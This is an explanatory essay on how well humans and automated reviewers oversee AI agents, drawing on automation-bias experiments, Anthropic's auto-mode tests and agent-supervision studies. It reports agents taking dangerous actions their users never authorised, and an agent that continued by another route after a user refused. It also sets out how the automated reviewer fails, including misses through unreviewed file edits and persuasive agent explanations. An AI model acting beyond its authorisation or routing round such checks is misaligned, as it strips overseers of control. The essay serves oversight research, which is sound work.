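Because assignment was random, the experiment is good evidence that access to AI caused people to learn less from these tasks. The whole session took about an hour, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasts. It also doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have. Participants used a chat assistant that only answered questions, so none of them supervised an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents would reduce learning further.

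They also grouped the AI users by how each one worked. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%, and seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more capable or curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

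In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either a coding agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they had been able to review each edit and read a summary of what the agent did. They had finished the program only minutes earlier, so their problem is closer to that of Bainbridge's operator with no feel for the plant than to that of one whose skill has decayed.

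How people use the time AI saves them may affect their skills more than how often they use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more, while the number of hints made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for that effort. These findings are correlational. The randomised comparison gave weak evidence in the same direction. People with cheap hints improved less than people with none, but the difference met only a looser standard of significance than researchers normally accept.

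### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say reliable oversight requires attention, awareness of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and that extended use of AI weakens all of these.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that couldn't have occurred in a 1983 plant, because the control system didn't learn from its operator. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the next user has even less reason to look closely. They present this as a possibility, and it depends on developers treating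 approval as proof of good work. They recommend comparing approvals with independent measures of how well people oversee agents.

Critics could say that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also cite users' own accounts of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well anyone oversees an agent, and the critics have some support from the Norwegian doctors, who detected about as many polyps after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. But the clerk's agent isn't going away, so an effect that lasts only while the AI is in use would still last as long as the clerk has the job.

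Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving users clearer explanations and fuller logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations only help people who engage with them, and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The students who had edits and summaries to read but still didn't understand their code are evidence for this reply.

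Mitchell and colleagues argue that safety rules require oversight now. They are replying to people who expect oversight to become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want, which they say relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. Partial progress also creates a problem. An agent that makes one serious mistake a month needs less correcting than one that makes ten a day, but its supervisor is more likely to have stopped checking its work.

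The most damaging objection, in my absence of any better label for it, concerns the slogan itself.

Handing over the work, rather than overseeing it, leaves people unprepared. A clerk who decides what an invoice should cost before looking at the agent's figure is overseeing and practising at once. The findings on independent effort, and the two programmers who questioned the AI's code, suggest that the problem is passive approval, not oversight in general. Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that rely on this distinction, including one in which users record their own decision before they see the agent's.

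### Bainbridge's remedies, applied to an agent

Bainbridge's first suggestion for preserving skill was that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The clerk could process the first five invoices every morning before seeing what the agent would have done. Some industries already require recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed US reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days. Practice alone may not be enough, because the Polish doctors had plenty of it and their detection rate still fell.

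Bainbridge wanted operators to practice on a simulator if they couldn't do the work by hand. Simulators are expensive for a reactor but cheap for an agent, since a company can replay last month's invoices on the same screen with a few errors added to see whether the reviewer catches them. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies over specific responses. A clerk trained only to compare amounts will approve a correct amount going to a fraudster's account, but one trained to ask what has changed since the last invoice is more likely to catch it.

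Planting errors in live work is riskier. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless recommend planted errors, with a break or retraining for people who miss them. A company could limit the loss of trust by telling the clerk that some errors are planted and revealing each one soon afterwards, so that the clerk doesn't blame the agent for it.

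Bainbridge suggested that displays show the target value next to the actual one. The clerk's screen could put each supplier's usual price and bank account beside the new ones. Bainbridge also mentioned a proposal to wire the most important displays directly to the plant, so that operators could still see them if the computer failed. The clerk's equivalent is the bank statement, which doesn't depend on the agent's report of what it paid. But Bainbridge wondered whether people would learn anything from a display they could absorb without thinking, so a very clear summary might save the clerk time today and leave a successor knowing less.

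Alarms should themselves be monitored for failure. If an automated reviewer checks the payments, the company can send it a fake bad invoice each morning to confirm that it still blocks them. Too many warnings would confuse the clerk, as Bainbridge said of flashing red lights, but the clerk should tolerate more of them when the reviewer is down. In Gan and Gan's example, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% during a failure raises the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6%, without any more skill at detecting them.

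Bainbridge also wanted automation to "fail obviously". Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. An agent that can't find an order hides the problem in a similar way if it picks the closest one and pays. It should stop and tell the clerk that the order is missing. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and this may be the remedy that suits agents best. A payment agent can stop by itself whenever a bank account changes or the automated reviewer goes offline, though the payment will then be late.

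The remedies cost money and can also go wrong. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the field's own standard solutions, which are training, procedures, design and automation. Any of these may increase the problem it was meant to reduce. In Bainbridge's example about procedures, companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Bainbridge's last irony is that the automation that needs human help least often may need the most spending on training people. A company whose agent hasn't made a bad payment all year will find that spending hard to justify.

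## What happened in experiments when automation did more and then failed

Bainbridge predicted that the more a machine does, the less fit its supervisor will be to take over. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested versions of this prediction by giving people different amounts of automation and then making it fail. The early results encouraged designers to prefer a middle level of automation, at which the person still does part of the work, but later results give less support for that preference.

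In most of these experiments, participants learn a task on a simulator, and the researchers give each person or session a level of automation. The automation works for a while, and the researchers measure routine performance. Then it stops or gives a wrong answer, and they measure how well the person recovers. Many researchers also collect participants' ratings of their workload and test their situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening in the task, what it means and what will probably happen next. One way to test it is to freeze the simulation at a random moment and ask participants questions about the situation.

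### Where the advice came from

In 1995 Endsley and a colleague automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying specialists' rules. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness of the situation. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working out answers to passively receiving them.

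In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) compared ten levels of automation they had devised by assigning four functions (monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out) to the person, the computer or both. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they reached it. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four 10-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times without warning, and the student had to work by hand for a minute.

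Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels of automation had benefits, but no single level was best at everything. Students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and choosing themselves and the computer only helped carry out their choices. They let the fewest boxes through at two higher levels, where the computer generated options alone or together with the student. Students recovered worst from failures at two levels that let them line up boxes in advance, apparently because they were thinking about the next boxes instead of the computer that had just stopped. One of these two levels was among the best for dealing with boxes, and the other was among the best for letting few through.

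The awareness results supported the advice even less. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer did some or all of the choosing, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen. Their workload was also lower, according to the full report of the experiment, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Taking a decision away from someone can therefore improve their awareness, at least when they were too busy before.

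A later experiment gives stronger support for intermediate automation. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had participants run a simulated chemical plant. Full automation was best at keeping the plant within its limits in normal conditions, but after a fault, participants were less aware of the situation and did worse than people running the plant by hand. At the intermediate level, the computer monitored the plant and suggested actions, the participant picked one, and the computer carried it out. These participants handled faults about as well as people working by hand, but the plant ran less well in normal conditions than under full automation.

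### A wrong diagnosis

The automation in those experiments mostly failed by stopping, but an AI agent is more likely to carry on and be wrong. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a computer's wrong advice even though they could have found out that it was wrong.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an alarm went off and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair while keeping the oxygen and pressure within limits. The researchers trained the students in one four-and-a-half-hour session and tested them in another. One group of 14 worked without help. A second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a third had one that also listed what to do. The fourth group's aid also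 carried out those steps once the student approved, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the three blocks between, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was imperfect and had warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

While the aids were right, students using them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. Users of the most automated aid took 21 seconds to identify a fault, against 28 for users of the other two. When the aids then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using them accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong.

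The students were about as likely to accept the wrong diagnosis however much the aid did afterwards. Six of 14 accepted it from the aid that only diagnosed, seven from the aid that recommended actions and five from the aid that carried them out, and differences this small could easily be chance. This matters for anyone designing an approval prompt, because leaving the action to the student gave no protection once the student believed the diagnosis.

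Of the 18 students who agreed with the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. During the correct diagnoses, the 18 had spent about as long on each reading as the students who later caught the error. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down and the 18 did not. A record that a reviewer opened all the right files is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer took in what was there.

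### Combining 18 experiments

Experiments of this size can easily disagree by chance. In 2014 a group that included Onnasch, Wickens and Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. They were testing what they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the prediction that with more automation, people perform better and have less work while it functions, but do worse when it fails.

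A standard meta-analysis averages effect sizes, but too few of the original papers reported them, so the group used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and then by how well people did. They counted two conditions as tied on performance if the difference wasn't statistically significant. To measure how well the two rankings agreed, they used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if every step up in automation came with a better result, −1 if every step came with a worse one, and 0 if there was no pattern. They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

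| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it stopped | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though the last two are only borderline significant. Results varied a lot between experiments. In Endsley's 1995 study, the correlation was −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. In the 1999 study, it was +0.60 for awareness and close to zero for performance after a failure.

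The group's best-known finding is that the harm begins when automation goes beyond gathering or analysing information and also helps to choose or carry out an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. A boundary there is plausible, since people tend to remember and understand a choice better when they made it themselves. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the correlation, because only two of the six experiments tested what happened when people went back to working by hand, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both.

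Ranking also has a serious drawback, which is that it ignores the size of differences, as the life-support experiment shows. In the final block, the students who had used the most automated aid were somewhat worse than the others at keeping the oxygen within limits. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence for this weak, and found nothing similar in the students' diagnoses. But in a ranking, the most automated aid simply comes last and the other two tie. Two of the three pairs count against automation and the third is a tie, which gives a tau of −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82, and tau would be the same if those students had done far worse.

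So the meta-analysis is decent evidence that a trade-off exists in tasks like these, but not evidence of its size. It gives a 12-person experiment as much weight as a 100-person one, and a small experiment that misses a real effect counts as a tie. The group saw no level below which more automation was free of risk, and doubted any simple rule that medium is best. People who quote the group in favour of middle levels often leave this out. Its narrower advice was to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if it would matter a lot that they can take over after a failure.

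### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning had already criticised these 18 experiments for relying mostly on students. They also think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that combining the results of simple experiments therefore won't predict what happens in a power station.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The operators used a computer system that helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and in some scenarios a valve failed to close. With more automation, the operators handled the failure no worse and scored better on the researchers' measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the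 lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. Their most important objection is that the automation never failed. The valve failed, but the system guiding the operators kept working, and there is little reason to expect a working aid to make people worse at handling a broken valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have shown a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference.

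They also objected to the awareness measure. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, and a well-trained operator might know that without knowing whether a particular valve was open at that moment. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack model predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance hadn't changed.

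The first objection seems decisive to me as a matter of logic, if "the lumberjack effect" means what its inventors say it means.

The operators' results are still useful because they cover a different and common situation, in which the automation works and something else breaks. They also leave the lumberjack effect without a convincing demonstration among experts in a complex setting, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance there is an open question. The other evidence from realistic work is mixed. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, tested several levels of automation in a complex control task. People reported less workload with more automation, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting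 results about how hard drivers work when they supervise a partly automated car.

### The break-even failure rate

Even if the trade-off is real for some task, more automation can be the better choice when failures are rare enough. Let *g* be the extra automation's gain each time it works, *L* the extra loss each time it fails, and *p* the share of cases in which it fails. More automation is better on average when (1 − *p*) × *g* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* is below the break-even rate of *g* / (*g* + *L*).

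In the life-support experiment, the aid raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 36 points when it was wrong (57%, against 93% without the aid). The break-even error rate is therefore roughly 9 / (9 + 36), or 20%, and students would make fewer mistakes overall with an aid that was wrong less often than that. If a mistake caused by the aid did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even rate would fall to about 2.4%. Both rates are based on a single wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Students whose aid was often wrong would presumably trust it less, so its errors would lower their accuracy less.

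With more than two levels of automation, there is more than one break-even rate. This example uses invented numbers and counts only the time of the clerk whose AI agent pays invoices. An ordinary invoice takes the clerk 4 minutes by hand, 1 minute at an approval prompt, and no time if the agent pays without asking. The invoices the agent gets wrong are awkward ones that take 10 minutes by hand. If a wrong payment goes out, the clerk spends another 6 hours getting the money back. The clerk's catch rate, the share of wrong payments stopped at the prompt, is five in six.

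A wrong invoice therefore takes 10 minutes by hand, 370 minutes if the agent pays without asking, and an average of 70 minutes with a prompt. The table shows the clerk's average time per invoice, including the wrong ones.

| How often the agent is wrong | By hand | Agent asks before paying | Agent pays without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | **4.6 minutes** | 7.9 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 4.1 minutes | **1.7 minutes** | 3.7 minutes |
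| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 minutes | 1.1 minutes | **0.4 minutes** |

Asking, the middle of the three levels, is best only when the agent is wrong between 1 time in 301 and 1 time in 21. If errors are more frequent than that, the level with less initiative is better, and if they are rarer, the level with more initiative is better.

The range of error rates at which asking is best also depends on the clerk. If the clerk gets tired and catches only half the wrong payments, a wrong invoice takes up 190 minutes on average with a prompt, and asking is best only when between 1 in 181 and 1 in 61 invoices are wrong. If the clerk catches nothing, asking wastes a minute per invoice. This may be why the experiments didn't identify a single best level of automation. The best level depends on the failure rate, how serious a failure is and the person, and all three were fixed in each experiment.

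### From simulators to agents

Each fault in the simulated space capsule set off an alarm and had a correct diagnosis, and a trained student could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. An AI agent's mistake usually comes without an alarm. A coding agent that misunderstands a request, for example, may write a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. The students' 57% success at catching the wrong diagnosis could therefore overstate how often people would catch an agent's mistakes. But experience gave the students no reason to distrust the aid until it failed, while most people who use agents have seen them make mistakes.

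The results on returning to manual work probably apply least to AI agents, because the user can usually pause an agent. They are more relevant when the agent manages a live system, such as a company's servers during an outage.

Automation bias should transfer much better, because a user at an approval prompt is doing nearly what those students did. The students saw the aid's answer, could check the evidence with a click, and had seen the aid be right many times in a row. If a coding agent reports that 340 files are unused and leaves the user to delete them, the user still makes the decision, according to the scale. But the report is a diagnosis, and if it wrongly includes a file that is needed, a user who believes it will delete that file just as the agent would have. Having an agent recommend instead of act protects people only if they check what the recommendation is based on.

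The argument over the nuclear study also applies to AI agents, because the effect of a failure depends on what has failed. If a server crashes while a coding agent is working properly, a more capable agent may well help the user find out why. But if the agent has misread the server's logs, the same capability makes its wrong explanation more convincing. A test that only crashes the server would miss errors made by the agent itself.

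Finally, the researchers chose how often their automation would fail, whereas a company has to estimate its agent's failure rate from the mistakes people find. Suppose the tired clerk, who catches half the wrong payments, has caught errors in 1 of every 200 payments, and nobody has found the rest yet. The agent looks reliable enough to pay without asking, since 1 in 200 is below the break-even rate of 1 in 181. But it is actually wrong 1 time in 100, so the company should keep the prompt.

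## How much people catch when they supervise AI agents

The company with the tired clerk needed to know the clerk's catch rate to judge its payment agent. Few companies know their own staff's catch rate, but researchers have started to measure it for people who supervise AI agents. In the studies so far, it ranges from about one in seven to about two in three. It depends on what people are looking for and on whether they check the agent's plan, its individual actions, the work in progress or the finished result.

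### Four places to check

When the coding agent has to free some disk space, its user could check it at any of these four points and would see something different at each.

| Where the user checks | What the user sees | What the user can still change | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Find unused files, delete them, run the tests" | Everything | Which files the agent will count as unused |
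| Each action | One deletion command in an approval prompt | That command | What the command will do to files it doesn't name |
| The running work | A stream of commands and messages | Whatever the agent hasn't done yet | One bad command among many good ones |
| The finished result | A summary, the remaining files and the test results | Only what a backup can restore | A deleted file that none of the tests use |

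No single check is enough to supervise an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a high-level plan doesn't let a user catch low-level errors in carrying it out. If the agent does something irreversible before asking, the user is only being notified and has no control over it.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts. In "a priori control", developers set limits and write standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. In co-planning, they draft a plan with the agent and break the job into small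 pieces. The other two forms are real-time monitoring, in which developers watch the agent and step in, and post hoc review, in which they inspect and correct what it produced.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When developers did notice trouble midway, it was often from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. One had found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, and that the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

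Most of what they described was post hoc review, which was hard because they hadn't written the code themselves. Whenever the agent fixed one thing, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. They coped by using four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
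- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But several of them can fail together. If an agent misunderstands a request, its plan, program and tests may all contain the same misunderstanding. Interviews can't measure how often that happens or how often developers notice, so we need experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are.

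### 1,053 planted commands

The largest such experiment tested approval prompts. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, wanted to compare human approval with "auto mode", which uses an automated reviewer instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

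The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

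| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone and 76 points more than a person alone.

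A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They refused only 6, so the commands that got past the reviewer were apparently harder for people to catch too.

A person might contribute more if they saw only the few actions that the reviewer found doubtful. These testers met the dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, and someone with fewer actions to check might look at each more carefully.

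### From testers to users

The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to developers in general. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. People with years of their own work on the computer might read more carefully. On the other hand, the task should have been easier because the testers knew someone was evaluating them and the commands were clearly dangerous. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it announced auto mode as the new default in the same article.

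Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Most prompts are for harmless commands that users ought to approve, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. It doesn't prove trust either, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of these actions, while letting through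 94.1% of those the task required.

Several differences could explain why this catch rate is more than four times as high as Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, which gave them a reason to keep reading the prompts. The two experiments also count different things. One of Yan's seven actions was buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and a participant may have approved it because they wanted the pass, not because they missed a problem.

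Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts. A third group, who set standing rules before the day began, blocked even fewer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulated tired approvers, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Yan's second group was asked about every action that went too far and still did no better. But a session of 18 actions may be too short to tire people, in which case a shorter list would help little.

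The wording of approval prompts may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These are reports of individual cases, so they don't show how often users catch a bad command, but they suggest that some users who read the prompt carefully would still have approved it.

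### The automated reviewer's own mistakes

Auto mode, the alternative to human approval, also makes mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison noted that even in Anthropic's experiment, it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the reviewer works. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the user can normally check and undo such edits later. Most other actions go to a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't. A fast check, tuned to block when in doubt, runs first, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the fast one flagged.

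Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5%. The company also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The reviewer missed 17% of these. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

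In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission for a destructive step that the user never mentioned. Users who review the agent's actions themselves have an advantage, at least when they are paying attention, because they know what they meant.

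Even a reviewer that rarely blocks harmless actions can block more of them than dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates above, the reviewer would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless actions, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes do little harm as long as the agent can find another way to do the job. The user has to start approving actions by hand only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. But a user who has learned that most blocks are mistakes may approve the next blocked action too easily.

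*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which the reviewer did far worse. The tasks were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised, and the test examined 253 actions that changed something. The system let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked, largely because the agent made changes through file edits, which the reviewer doesn't check. The tasks were chosen to be difficult, so this isn't an estimate for everyday work. But it shows that a high catch rate for clearly dangerous commands may not carry over to actions that are dangerous only because of what the user meant.

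In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had strengthened the reviewer after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. But it comes from real projects, and the difference is in the same direction.

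Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unless they change the setting, many people who used to be approvers are now closer to observers.

The evidence supports this change for users who approve prompts without reading them, but not for everyone. When Anthropic first described the reviewer, it said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Going by the 52 real cases, a user would have to catch more than 83% of dangerous actions to do better than the reviewer. Some careful users may manage that, but hardly anyone has measured their own catch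 rate.

### Reviewing the plan first

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a rejection doesn't always mean the user caught an error. A plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a good plan after thinking of a better idea. To compare how often users catch errors, someone would have to plant errors in both plans and action requests.

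*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. A computer-use agent operates websites and programs through the screen, as a person would. In the study, 48 participants supervised such agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the user. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did much less to improve users' chances of correcting the problematic actions that did occur and that they could see.

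A hypothetical example shows why this distinction is important. Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 30 of 100 tasks, and its user corrects 40% of them, leaving 18 uncorrected. If agreeing on a plan first cuts the problematic actions to 15, and the user still corrects 40%, 9 remain uncorrected. That is half as many, although the user is no better at catching mistakes. A company that looked only at the results might conclude that its staff had become better supervisors, and be surprised when they missed a problem that the plan hadn't prevented.

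So there is a good case for reviewing plans, mainly to prevent problems. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study used co-planning for this purpose, and found it easier to settle the design before the agent started than to change the code afterwards. The risk is that they later treat the plan they approved as evidence of what the agent did. In the disk-space example, "delete unused files" is a sensible plan even if the agent then deletes the wrong files.

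Participants' interventions depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. Stopping an action may not solve the problem. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then continued with a different approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

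### Watching a web agent

Users who watch an agent work might notice more than users who only answer its prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with manipulative designs such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden charges. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on another eight. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause to examine an action or skip if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

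Supervising the agent seemed to help. In 14 of the 16 tasks, participants who supervised it avoided the manipulation at least as often as people working alone, and in 10 they avoided it more often. Across all tasks, they avoided it an average of 85% of the time, compared with 72% for people working alone.

Operator accounts for some of this success, however. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Participants who supervised it in those 11 tasks avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time. In the other five, where the decision depended most on the person, they avoided it only 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people who did the same tasks alone.

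Participants often avoided a manipulation without noticing it. Many abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it had no downside in the study because nobody needed the things they were buying. When Tang and colleagues asked about manipulative designs, participants said they hadn't noticed any in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

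A 7-point gap in such a small study could easily be chance, but the interviews show how supervision could narrow people's attention. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing left them less attention for how the website was influencing it.

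### Checking the finished work

Users who don't watch an agent can still read its trace, the record of its steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on how well people find errors this way. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used or reviewed a web agent called Magentic-UI.

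In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. The record contained the information they needed, but they found it long and repetitive.

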